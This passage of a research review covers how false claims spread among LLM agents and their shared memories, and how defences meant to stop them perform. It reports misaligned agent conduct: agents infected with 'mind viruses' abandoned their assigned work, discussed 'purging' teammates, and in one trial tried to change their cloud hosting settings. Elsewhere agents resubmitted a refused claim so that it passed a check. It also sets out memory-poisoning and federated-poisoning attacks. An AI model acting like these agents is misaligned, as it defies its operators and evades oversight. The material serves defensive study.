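The scale-free network did worst even though it has fewer connections than the mesh, which again suggests that errors at hubs are dangerous. Jamshidi also calculated a reproduction number, the average number of further errors that one error causes. It was 0.86 in the undefended ring, so errors should have died out, yet they grew by 18 per cent, as measured by the amplification factor. One possible explanation is that the reproduction number includes only errors passed between agents, while attackers and the agents' own mistakes kept adding new ones.

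### When the answer is right but the shared record is wrong

Most of these experiments examine the final answer or the agents' messages. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also examines what a team leaves for later use. In an example adapted from the paper, a team plans flood relief for the north side of a city while its shared notes wrongly list an eastern road as open. The team can choose the correct northern route without consulting that entry, so the error goes unnoticed until someone sends an ambulance east.

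The OffQuery benchmark uses medical cases and reports from disasters. It divides the facts among several agents, gives one agent plausible false evidence and puts related falsehoods into the information all agents share. It then measures whether the team identifies the unreliable agent, reconstructs an accurate shared record and answers the question.

Averaged over 21 combinations of model and setting, teams answered 64.7 per cent of questions correctly but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3 per cent of the time. Their shared records scored 43.1 per cent. The gap between answers and records was particularly wide for GPT-5 in one medical setting, where 86.2 per cent of answers were right but the records scored 33.2 per cent.

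The record score falls when true facts are missing as well as when false ones remain. Even when all the information was true, dividing it among agents lowered the score by about 34 per cent compared with keeping it all in one system, so poor records are partly due to lost knowledge. The rate of correct answers fell by only 7 to 12 per cent.

Explanations for correct answers rarely mentioned the false facts, which suggests that many teams succeeded because the question didn't depend on those facts. When Wan and colleagues asked for broader treatment plans based on records that still contained errors, 43 per cent of the plans were inconsistent with those based on the accurate record.

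They also tested a repair method, ReGround, which looks for agents whose evidence conflicts, asks the remaining agents which side they can support, and then checks each fact in the shared record against trusted sources. On average, it roughly quadrupled the rate at which teams identified the unreliable agent, and it improved the record score by 83 per cent and task accuracy by 18 per cent in relative terms. These results have limited scope because exactly one agent had false evidence in the main tests, and the method was set up to find one. Another limitation is that ReGround removes shared facts that no trusted source supports, which could include a true observation that only one agent could make.

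### Why the studies disagree

The studies started their errors in different ways and counted different things as failure.

| Study | Source of the error | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, notice | Standing instructions to one agent | Agents that repeated or relied on it |
| Xie and colleagues, messages | One injected message | Final products that contained it |
| Becker and colleagues | A false passage read by some agents | Wrong final answers |
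| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | Unsupported claims in each text |
| Jamshidi | The models' own mistakes, with or without an attack | False claims in each round |
| Wan and colleagues | False evidence, private and shared | Wrong answers and inaccurate records |

Comparisons within a single study give the most reliable explanations because little else changed. The tests with injected messages show the effect of apparent authority, the debates show the effect of the number of misinformed agents, and Wan and colleagues show how the results depend on what researchers choose to measure.

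An error with a permanent source is also harder to remove than one an agent makes once. The outdated notice stayed in one agent's instructions throughout, so that agent could reintroduce it even after a teammate had rejected it. The hallucinations in the chains had no permanent source, and the next agent could write something else.

Whether an agent can check a claim against general knowledge probably also matters a great deal, although none of these studies tested this separately. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, an agent that hadn't read the false passage could often answer from general knowledge. An agent revising a text about photosynthesis can often do the same. But an agent can't know from general knowledge whether a data source moved last week, so unless it looks this up, it has little reason to prefer its own guess to a teammate's report.

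Likewise, if one of the ten customer-service agents writes that 20 per cent off a £50 order is £15, any teammate can redo the sum, but most of them lack the experience to check agent 4's rule about loyalty points.

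## What can a deliberately planted falsehood do?

Deliberate poisoning is more dangerous than honest error because an attacker can choose which falsehood to plant. Someone who wanted to mislead the ten customer-service agents would choose a claim that few of them could check, such as the one about loyalty points.

An attacker can plant a falsehood at a hub, whereas an honest error starts wherever an agent happens to make it. They can also word the claim persuasively, for example with the kind of appeal to company policy that worked in the tests by Xie and colleagues. And they can make several false reports agree, while chance errors usually conflict.

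### How one participant can move an average

In federated averaging, the server combines updates that it can't check against the agents' raw data. Suppose five agents send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 for the same weight, and the last agent is hostile. The mean is 54/5, or 10.8, more than ten times the honest agents' mean of 1.0. If the hostile update is x, the mean is (4 + x)/5, which has no upper limit. Adding honest agents makes the mean grow more slowly with x but doesn't cap it.

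The server can shrink any update that exceeds a maximum size. With a maximum of 2, the mean of the five updates would be 1.2. But the server has to know how large an honest update can be, and the hostile agent can still shift the result slightly.

Other rules replace the mean itself:

- The median takes the middle value.
- A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values, then averages the rest.
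- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps only the update that lies closest to its neighbours.

To apply Krum, the server sets f, the number of hostile agents to withstand. For each of the n updates, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, then keeps the update with the smallest sum. With five updates and f = 1, the server sums over two neighbours for each update. The sum for an update of 1.0 is 0² + 0.1², or 0.01, while the sum for 50 is about 4,792.

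| Rule | Result for the five updates | Hostile agents it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.8 | None |
| Median | 1.0 | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.03 | As many as it drops at each end |
| Krum | 1.0 | Fewer than half of n − 2 |

Among 100 agents, the median can withstand 49 hostile ones and Krum 48. If two of five agents sent 50 and the honest ones sent 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the median would be 1.1, which is within the range of the honest values, but if three sent 50, the median would be 50.

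A result within the honest range can still be harmful. A shift from 1.0 to 1.1 is small, but similar shifts in every round can add up. These limits are also based on the number of participants, so they offer little protection if one person can register most of the agents. Even when nobody is hostile, Krum loses the precision that agents gain by averaging, because it keeps one update and discards the rest.

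### Why honest minorities look like attackers

Suppose the ten shop agents each report the chance that a cancellation leads to a refund. Agents 1 to 8 report 1, while agents 9 and 10 correctly report 0 for their own shops. The median is 1, and so are Krum's choice and a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end. All three rules therefore discard the knowledge that agents 9 and 10 need.

Two attackers who wanted the group to expect store credit could send the same two zeros as agents 9 and 10, and a rule that uses only the numbers couldn't tell the two cases apart. The ordinary mean, 0.8, at least reflects the disagreement.

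To do better, the server needs more information, such as which policy each shop follows. Filtering by scope, as in Hou's FedWorld, can then keep a local rule without imposing it on everyone. But the same filtering could protect a false rule if enough agents collude to present it as their group's custom.

### False reports about the road

Fabricated data can also mislead vehicles that share what their sensors detect. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024), Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested such attacks in simulated traffic. More than 86 per cent of the attacks distorted another vehicle's picture of its surroundings, which could make it brake hard or increase the risk of a collision. Their defence lets honest vehicles check the shared data against each other's observations. It detected 91.5 per cent of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent.

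Even a 3 per cent false-alarm rate could be high on a real road. Suppose the same rates applied to each message, and one message in 1,000 was fabricated. Out of 10,000 messages, the check would catch about nine of the ten fabricated ones but would also flag about 300 honest ones. If a vehicle braked at every alarm, it would nearly always brake unnecessarily.

Cross-checking also can't help when only one vehicle can see the place in question, as with CALL's messages about hidden cars.

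### When false reports disrupt cooperation

False reports can also stop agents from acting together. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which each agent chooses "stag" or "hare". Hare always earns two points. Stag earns four if enough agents choose it and nothing otherwise. In the main setting, at least three agents in a group of five had to choose stag.

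The agents chose in turn, and each could read all earlier reports. The software reversed some agents' choices. It showed each reversed choice to the other agents with a matching justification, and also used it to decide the outcome. No agent knew about the reversals.

Groups succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one corrupted agent but 12 per cent of the time with four. Most of this drop comes directly from reversing the corrupted agents' choices rather than from a collapse of trust. Even if all five agents choose stag, reversing three choices leaves two stags, so the hunt fails however much the agents trust each other. When Liu and colleagues applied the same threshold to the agents' original choices, the success rate with four corrupted agents was 78 per cent.

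The false reports probably also affected the agents' decisions. Honest agents chose stag less often as corruption increased, and they were much more likely to choose it when more of the earlier reports were "stag". But the main setting had no runs without corruption for comparison. A test that altered only the reports, and still carried out the original choices, would show more clearly how much harm the lies alone do.

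### One fabricator among six agents

Yu, Wang and colleagues came closer to such a test in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026). They invented 540 false claims, each placing a named thing in a category it did not belong to. In each group of six agents, one promoted a claim and the other five had no instruction to favour it. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, exchanged messages and updated their private memories. The agent promoting the claim published a supporting article every round, and so did any honest agent that accepted it.

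The table shows how often honest agents accepted the claims, first when asked directly and then after ten rounds. The ten-round rate is an average over three network layouts.

| Model | Asked directly | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
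| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

A model that rejects a false claim on its own may therefore accept it in a group. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Qwen3-8B accepted an average of 85.0 per cent of the claims, and the larger Qwen3-32B accepted more.

Some of this acceptance is understandable. The simulated web had no mention of the invented things until the fabricator wrote about them, so an agent that searched for a new product found only articles supporting it. But the four Qwen models also accepted an average of 82.4 per cent of the claims that Yu and colleagues had classed as impossible, compared with 97.8 per cent of the most plausible ones. Their acceptance rate was lower in mathematics, at 72.4 per cent, than in commerce, at 98.1 per cent.

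The network layout affected how quickly agents accepted a claim, but for most models it made little difference to how many eventually did. This fits the set-up, in which every agent could search the same web whoever its neighbours were. Adding fabricators also made little difference, because one had already convinced most of the group. With five honest agents, going from one fabricator to five raised acceptance from 84.4 to 88.5 per cent.

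In tests with two small models, removing the fabricator didn't undo the damage. Yu and colleagues silenced it after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility.

They then compared several defences. The two corrections began only after the claim had spread and the fabricator had gone.

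| Defence | Honest agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Label marking the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent | 27.8% |

The official label may have done little because the pages that carried it didn't mention the invented things, and so didn't contradict the claim. The direct correction worked much better, but somebody first had to discover that the claim was false. Even with the correction, more than a quarter of the honest agents accepted the claim. The starting figure matches the results for Qwen3-8B, a small model, so stronger models might respond differently.

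### Ideas that agents pass on

A fabricated claim can spread even if nobody asks agents to repeat it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that also lead the agents who adopt them to recruit others. They developed these "mind viruses" with an automated search and tested them in two settings.

In the first setting, six coding agents worked on a shared software project. One of them carried the virus and could only send messages. Two of the four ideas tested, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly benign. The other two were calls for the supremacy of one country and for the supremacy of AI systems. At the end, a language model read the other agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the idea.

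The benign ideas spread in most of the models tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted the idea stopped their assigned work, and some discussed "purging" teammates that had not joined. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to change settings on the cloud service that hosted it. Few other agents adopted the idea when the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary.

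The second setting tested whether a virus could survive a long chain of brief meetings. An infected agent talked to a new one, and if the new agent became infected, it then met others. Between meetings, each agent lost its conversation and kept only its files. If an infected agent passes on the virus in half of its meetings, it must meet more than two agents to infect more than one on average, much as in the contagion model of Xie and colleagues.

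Some viruses kept spreading but lost their original content. One began by promoting American dominance and ended as advice about depending on a particular kind of computer system. Another began as a call for AI rights, but after several meetings only the idea of a chain of minds remained. Viruses that agents copied word for word changed much less. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested viruses that called for an action, such as deleting files, and some of these spread at fairly constant rates from one meeting to the next.

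The model also mattered in this setting, but the pattern was different. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely rejected the action viruses, while GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents without a task or a defined role were easier to infect. Having a task helped mainly by distracting infected agents from passing the virus on. Agents were more suspicious when they believed they were talking on a social network.

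A short warning about self-spreading patterns of thought protected agents almost completely. It still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop viruses that could overcome it. In many cases, a warned agent persuaded an infected one to remove the virus from its files.

The warning worked much better than the weak reminder tested by Yu and colleagues, probably in part because it described a feature shared by all mind viruses, their attempt to get themselves passed on. False claims about products have no such shared feature, so an agent told to judge the evidence still has to work out which evidence is false. The experiments also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

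Papadopoulos and colleagues describe mind viruses as a real but currently limited risk. When they replaced direct messages with posts on a simulated social network, their search found no virus that spread successfully through posts alone. But they developed most of their viruses for two models, so a different search might find stronger ones.

Where an agent stores an idea also affects how often the idea spreads. In the chain, agents could edit a file that the software inserted into their system prompt (their standing instructions). Agents that had saved an action virus in that file infected their next partner 55 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for agents that had saved it in another file.

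In research it named MemoryTrap, Cisco found a related weakness in Anthropic's Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. Poisoned memory could make the agent present insecure practices as authoritative recommendations, without any security warnings. As of version 2.1.50, Anthropic has removed user memories from the system prompt, which Cisco says significantly reduces the problem.

### One poisoned record in five memory systems

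Moving memories out of the system prompt gives them less authority, but agents still read them. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), follows a single piece of planted text through an agent's memory over many tasks. For example, an email might falsely claim that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that believed the email might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory could store the claim as the user's preference and leak every later invoice too.

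In the main test, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna carried out a series of tasks in office work, travel, banking or workplace chat. The planted text appeared once, in a tool result during the first task. Each later task began with a fresh context and whatever the memory system retrieved. Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems, first with ordinary planted text and then with text optimised for each system.

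| Memory system | Runs where the text entered memory | Later tasks where it was retrieved | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | The same, with optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

The systems differed partly because they process records differently. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, which may have removed the planted text in some runs. Graphiti nearly always stored the text, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, and these often left the planted text out. Both systems reduced the harm without having to recognise the text as an attack. With Letta, the optimised text was retrieved only slightly more often than the ordinary text, but the agent was much more likely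 to act on it.

The agents also produced new poisoned records when they followed the planted text and wrote accounts of what they had done, which later searches could return. With ordinary planted text, 18 to 40 per cent of the retrievals that contained poison included at least one of these later records, depending on the system. Such a record can look like a precedent, as agent 2's note about changing an address did.

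A fuller memory weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues filled each system with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before running a longer series of mixed tasks. Agents then acted on the planted text in at most about 5 per cent of later tasks, and agents using Letta never did. Yet in 45 per cent of runs with Memora, the agent still followed the planted text at least once, which may be enough to cause harm if the task is a bank transfer.

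These tests followed one agent at a time and didn't evaluate any defences. In a store that several agents share, the same record could reach agents that never saw the original email.

### Summaries that pass a safety filter

A filter that checks memories for harmful text can miss influence that survives in harmless-looking words. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 pairs of simulated online discussions. Both discussions in a pair began with the same post, but the first agent to reply was hostile in one and constructive in the other. Later agents had neutral instructions and read a running summary of the discussion and the message they were answering.

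An automatic classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the alarm threshold. Every summary scored below the threshold, and those from the hostile discussions averaged 0.085. Yet the replies that followed scored 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive discussions. Part of that 0.140 gap could have come from the message each agent was answering, but the gap was still 0.097 when agents saw only the summary. A summary can leave out every insult and still describe a bitter argument, and later agents may continue in the same tone.

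Rewriting summaries that the filter judged unsafe left a gap of 0.086. When Wang and colleagues instead removed or rewrote hostile messages before anything was summarised, the gap fell below 0.001. The filter worked less well on summaries because summarising had already turned open hostility into mild wording that it could not detect.

The size of the effect depends on the model. These results come from GPT-4o mini, but with Llama 3.1 8B the gap was only 0.015 even without protection. The experiment also measured tone, not factual accuracy, so it gives only indirect evidence about false claims.

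Still, a filter could have just as little to detect in a summary that omits the source of a factual claim, even if the only source was a customer with something to gain.

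## Can a shared store keep false claims out, and remove them later?

Developers can use an admission policy to refuse false claims when agents propose them to a shared store, and a removal procedure to withdraw any that get in. In the most detailed test so far, most admission policies either let in many falsehoods or kept out most truths. Removal can work well if agents record which existing entries they derived each new one from, but they often leave this out.

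### How the Correlated Promotion Benchmark works

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to measure what happens after a store admits a false claim. Six agents share one store for six rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. Some agents receive short source documents, each with a label such as "web text" or "register document".
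2. The agents read the current entries in the store.
3. They propose one-sentence claims and list the documents and earlier entries behind each one.
4. The admission policy decides what to do with each claim. It can admit the claim, ask for more evidence, leave the claim with the agent that proposed it, or abstain.
5. From the next round on, every agent can read the admitted claims.

After the last round, a separate agent, the consumer, answers a question using only the store. The software logs every read and write, so the researchers can see which agents read a false claim. The consumer's answer shows whether it adopted the claim.

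All the facts are invented. In one scenario, two agents each read in the second round that a different person has become head of a county board. Two rounds later, another agent receives a register document that confirms one of the two claims. Because the researchers wrote the documents, they know which claims are true and which documents copy others, but the policies don't have this information.

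Li and colleagues ran 100 episodes with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 5. In each episode, the same model played all six agents and the consumer.

### Eight admission policies compared

Two of the eight policies mark the extremes by admitting everything or nothing. The other six try to tell good claims from bad ones:

- The majority vote admits a claim if a cited document supports it and nothing in view contradicts it.
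- The language-model judge reads the claim, its cited documents and the existing entries, then decides.
- The source-type gate requires support from a recent document with an authoritative label, and no contradiction.
- Three copy-discounting rules try not to count the same source twice. One requires two supporting documents after merging near-identical texts. Another, DEPEN, looks for suspicious patterns of agreement. The last, from *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), sends claims with correlated support to a reviewer.

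The table shows how often the consumer gave a false answer, and how often it gave the true answer when the scenario had one. Each range covers the four models.

| Policy | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Language-model judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Source-type gate | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Copy-discounting rules | 11–18% | 13–17% |
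| Admit nothing | 0% | 0% |

The source-type gate did best overall. In their summary, Li and colleagues compare its false-answer rate of 6 to 9 per cent with 22 to 47 per cent for the other policies that still let the consumer answer. That comparison excludes the Claude Opus 5 judge, which had 19 per cent false answers but only 40 per cent true ones. Judges varied a great deal between models, and the Qwen judge admitted every claim it was given.

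The copy-discounting rules admitted a smaller share of true claims (5 to 13 per cent) than of false ones (12 to 33 per cent). One likely reason is that the rules considered only the documents cited for each claim, and an agent usually cites only the documents it has received. If two agents each hold one piece of good evidence for a claim, each may submit the claim with only one source.

Better rules may be possible. In a separate test of 400 fixed cases, two simple trained classifiers chose the intended action about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the best hand-written rule. But the intended action came from a formula that counts independent sources, so these figures don't measure how well the classifiers recognise true claims. The classifiers also need all the evidence for a case at once, so Li and colleagues did not run them with live agents.

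### What one false entry does

When the store held one false claim and no true rival, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The setup helps explain the high rate. The consumer's instructions described the entries as vetted and told it to use nothing else, and it had no other source of information. The result shows that an agent that can't check a false entry is likely to repeat it. An agent that can look things up might do better.

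Storing a true claim alongside the false one made a large difference. In 160 cases with one of each, the consumer gave only the false answer 15 per cent of the time. In another 46 cases it gave both answers. Counting those, the false answer appeared in 60 per cent of cases with Qwen but only 16 per cent with Claude Opus 5. When the store held three or more false entries and a true one, the consumer gave only the false answer in 42 per cent of just 24 cases.

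All these cases come from scenarios in which an official document later confirmed the truth, so the true entry may have had an advantage that an ordinary correct claim would lack. Still, the result is a reason not to let a newer claim silently replace an older one. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) proposes a memory that keeps conflicting claims side by side instead of overwriting one.

### Copies, new wording and official labels

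Li and colleagues tested what the policies respond to by giving one agent two documents that made the same claim, which could be true or false. The second document was an exact copy of the first, a reworded copy, or an independent statement with an official label. The table shows how often each policy admitted the claim.

| Policy | Exact copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent source: false / true |
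|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 90% / 95% | 95% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Language-model judge | 55% / 50% | 57% / 55% | 80% / 93% |
| Source-type gate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |
| Two independent sources | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Perfect knowledge of copying | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

In most cells, the figures for false and true claims are close, so the form of the second document mattered more than whether the claim was true. Each figure includes only ten episodes per model, and only two of the four models ran every combination, so small differences mean little.

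Rewording copies defeated the rule that requires two independent sources, because the rule detects copies by their similar text. How well the source-type gate protects a store depends on how well the labels are protected. The gate refused reworded copies labelled as web text, but when Li and colleagues labelled the same kind of copy as a register document, the consumer's rate of false answers under the gate rose from zero to 70 per cent.

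The last row of the table shows a policy with perfect information about which documents were copies, which no real policy could have. It rejected every copy, true or false, but admitted 95 per cent of the false claims that had independent support. Perfect copy detection would prevent double counting, but two independent sources can still both be wrong.

### Where the false entries came from

Agents that read a falsehood in the store might repeat it and create more false entries. Li and colleagues tested this by switching off the agents' access to the store while the consumer could still read it. They used the policy that admits everything and ran 60 episodes with each of two models.

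| | Claude Opus 5, reading on | Claude Opus 5, reading off | Qwen, reading on | Qwen, reading off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per episode | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False entries in total | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| False answers | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

Reading the store made the Claude agents propose almost four times as many claims but barely increased the number of false entries. Nearly all the false entries came from the documents. However, repetition has no effect on a policy that admits every claim. Li and colleagues did not test whether the extra agreement would lead a policy that counts supporters to admit more false claims.

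### Mem0 and A-MemGuard

Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published systems, Mem0 and A-MemGuard. Mem0, a widely used memory program, uses a language model to compare each new fact with similar stored ones and determine whether to add, update or delete an entry. A-MemGuard defends against memory poisoning by checking whether a claim is consistent with related information.

With Mem0 as the store and no other filter, the consumer gave false answers in 32 to 51 per cent of cases, about the same as with the benchmark's own store. Mem0 merged between 5 and 86 per cent of admitted claims into existing entries, depending on the model. But it mostly merged false claims with existing false entries, which tidied the store without making it more accurate. Filtering claims through the source-type gate before they reached Mem0 reduced false answers to between 6 and 9 per cent.

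A-MemGuard's check rejected none of the false claims with Qwen or Claude Opus 5, 1 per cent with Gemma and 18 per cent with Llama. The false claims arrived with documents that supported them, so there was often no inconsistency to find. With Claude Opus 5, the check withheld about half of all claims, including a third of the true ones but none of the false ones. This test doesn't show how well A-MemGuard handles the deliberate attacks it was designed for.

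The benchmark's invented scenarios can show how a policy fails but not how often it would fail in a working company. Li and colleagues report the live results without significance tests. They used a language model to decide which proposed claims were false. In a sample of 120, its labels matched those of a person working independently 87 per cent of the time.

### The cost of requiring a second witness

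The example of the ten customer-service agents shows why it is hard to keep out false claims without losing true ones. Suppose again that each agent has met a random fifth of all possible situations. Out of 1,000 situations, about 268 will have only one witness. If agents misread 5 per cent of the situations they meet, about 13 of these single-witness claims will be false and 255 will be true.

Of the 268 claims, 255 are true and 13 are false. Requiring two independent witnesses keeps all of them out. This is better than admitting everything only if a false entry does more than 19 times as much harm as a true entry does good. That may be so for a rule about large refunds, but probably not for a tip on finding an order number.

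Agent 4's rule that cancelling wipes out loyalty points would be among the 13. Agent 6 might be the only one to have noticed, correctly, that the courier doesn't deliver to a certain island. Counting witnesses can't distinguish the two claims, because each has only one.

A source-type gate could require agents to cite an official record. Agent 6 could cite the courier's list of destinations. But agent 4 could also cite a genuine record from the order system, showing a cancellation followed by a balance of zero points. The record is accurate but agent 4's conclusion from it is wrong, so a gate that checks only the record's type would admit the false rule.

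New evidence can resolve this choice. A staff member could cancel a test order from an account with loyalty points and check whether the points disappear. Until then, the shared store could keep the rule and mark it as unconfirmed, although agents would have to heed the mark.

### Why deleting an entry isn't enough

None of the policies in the benchmark withdrew an entry, although the store allowed it, so all 1,695 false beliefs they admitted stayed in place. Deleting them might not have undone the damage, because agents may already have drawn conclusions from them.

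*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages cloud servers. After a brief network fault, the agent concludes that Database-3 has crashed. It shuts the database down and notes that it is sending all traffic to Database-1. An operator then restores Database-3 but leaves the agent's notes unchanged. The agent reads that Database-3 has crashed and shuts it down again.

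Deleting only the note about the crash would leave the note about the traffic. An agent that reads it may keep avoiding a working database, with no record of why.

Overwriting a false entry can also make an agent's mistakes harder to investigate. The blog post *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an agent that issues a wrong refund because it has the customer's subscription plan wrong. If the memory program has since replaced the old entry, investigators can't tell whether the agent acted before or after the correction. Marking the entry as withdrawn is safer, because agents stop using it but people can still read it.

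### Following the links between entries

A store can find the conclusions drawn from a false claim if every entry records what it was based on. These records form a derivation graph, in which each entry links to those derived from it. Suppose the store contains four entries, and a test order shows that the first is false.

| Entry | Based on | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cancelling after shipment wipes out loyalty points | Agent 4's case | Withdrawn |
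| 2. Customers with points shouldn't cancel | Entry 1 | Withdrawn |
| 3. Exchanges are quicker than refunds | Order records | Kept |
| 4. Offer exchanges to customers with points | Entries 2 and 3 | Checked again using only entry 3 |

A program starts at entry 1 and follows the links to entry 2 and then entry 4. Entry 3 doesn't depend on entry 1, so it stays. Entry 4 has one bad basis and one good one, so deleting it could lose useful advice.

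In He and Yu's design, Epistemic State Replication, a language model tries to rederive an entry that was withdrawn because it depended on a false claim, using any valid support that remains. If it succeeds, the program stores a replacement that no longer depends on the false claim. Otherwise the entry stays withdrawn. Raw observations go into a separate log that agents can add to but not change, so removing a conclusion doesn't erase the evidence.

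He and Yu prove that a belief that depended on the false claim remains only if the system has justified it again independently. The proof assumes that the recorded links are reliable. Somebody also has to identify the false claim first.

The researchers tested the design in a simulation where five language-model agents managed 100 cloud services. Temporary network faults made the agents believe that a database had crashed. When they restored only the database, the agents made an average of 6.4 further errors per fault. When the system also withdrew the false belief and its consequences, the average fell to 0.15.

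This is weak evidence for the size of the benefit, because it comes from one recorded run and He and Yu did not keep enough information to repeat it. They also compared against a system that left the false belief untouched. A fairer test would include a system that deletes the original false claim but not the claims derived from it, since finding those derived claims is the extra benefit of a derivation graph.

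### How MemTX checks, withdraws and repairs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, some of whom also built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, combine admission and removal in one system. MemTX treats writing something down and accepting it as true as separate steps. An agent's new entry is a draft, and most other agents can't see it until the system has made four checks:

1. The writer is confident enough, or the source has enough authority.
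2. The entry is valid at the present time.
3. The entry doesn't lose a conflict with an existing one. The system refuses an outdated claim that arrives after its replacement. Otherwise, the source with more authority wins, and a tie goes to a person for review.
4. The entry doesn't depend on anything that the system is withdrawing.

MemTX also blocks irreversible actions while certain drafts await a decision. If an agent notes that an order qualifies for a refund, for example, it cannot send the money until that entry is accepted.

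If an accepted entry turns out to be false, the system follows its links to everything derived from it. It revokes the beliefs, sets the summaries aside so that agents can rebuild them from valid sources, and records which actions somebody needs to reverse. If an action can't be reversed, such as a refund already paid, the system records the damage.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 cases with five language models. Sixty cases contained a trap, such as a polluted tool result or an outdated claim, and 30 were ordinary tasks that a system would fail if it blocked everything. MemTX succeeded in 76 to 96 per cent of cases and ranked first with four of the five models. With GPT-5.5, it scored 75.6 per cent, while a rival system, Cordon, scored 77.8 per cent after the researchers gave it the ability to withdraw descendants. That difference is too small to be meaningful.

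A further test used 24 refund episodes to measure harm, defined as an irreversible action based on a wrong value. MemTX caused none with any of the models. With GPT-5.5, the improved Cordon caused harm in a quarter of the episodes and completed only half of them, although it had scored similarly to MemTX on the main test.

When MemTX was run without withdrawing descendants, its success on the main test fell by about 11 percentage points, and removing the conflict check had a similar effect. These results support the basic idea, but the researchers designed the tests around the kinds of failure that MemTX addresses. They also had to rebuild most of the rival systems themselves.

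A computer search through 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system found no violation of its main rules. An earlier check had found a case where the system failed to withdraw some descendants, and the researchers fixed the fault. This kind of search can show that the program follows links correctly, but not that agents recorded every link.

### When agents leave out the links

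Missing source links are a serious weakness. In one group of tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX can block this if the agent declares where the information came from, but all five models failed every such case, both with MemTX and with all eight alternatives. Li and colleagues saw clearly that GPT-5.5 failed because it copied the content without declaring its source, so the system had no link to check.

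The Correlated Promotion Benchmark found the same weakness. Its instructions told agents to list any shared entry that a claim relied on. On the 60 basic episodes, the Qwen agents proposed 78 claims and listed no shared entries. A derivation graph built from such declarations may look complete even though it contains almost no links.

The software could instead link each new entry to everything its writer had recently read. That would miss fewer dependencies but record many that don't exist. If an agent reads ten entries before each write, and 2 per cent of entries later prove false, about 18 per cent of new entries would be linked to at least one false entry, even if the writer had ignored it. Withdrawing all of these new entries would destroy a lot of sound knowledge. Rechecking each one, as He and Yu propose, would preserve more of it but take much more work.

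Agents can also get round a check by trying again. In some of the harder tests, MemTX correctly refused an outdated claim because a newer one had arrived first. The agent then started afresh and resubmitted it. The newer entry was now part of the agent's starting point, so MemTX no longer flagged the outdated claim as late and accepted it because its source had more authority. With three of the five models, none of the systems caught these outdated claims.

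*MemTxn* (2026), a different system despite the similar name, rejects changes that no source supports and can restore the memory's complete earlier state after a fault. This doesn't depend on links between entries. But if someone discovers a false entry a month later, restoring the state before it would also discard the true entries added since.

### Recording why a belief changed

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, University of Liverpool, 2026) proposes recording more than each belief's parents. Each record contains the belief's strength, its uncertainty, the evidence behind it, the reliability of its source, and how open it is to manipulation. The system blocks a large change to a belief when the change has little evidence behind it and exploits the belief's openness to manipulation.

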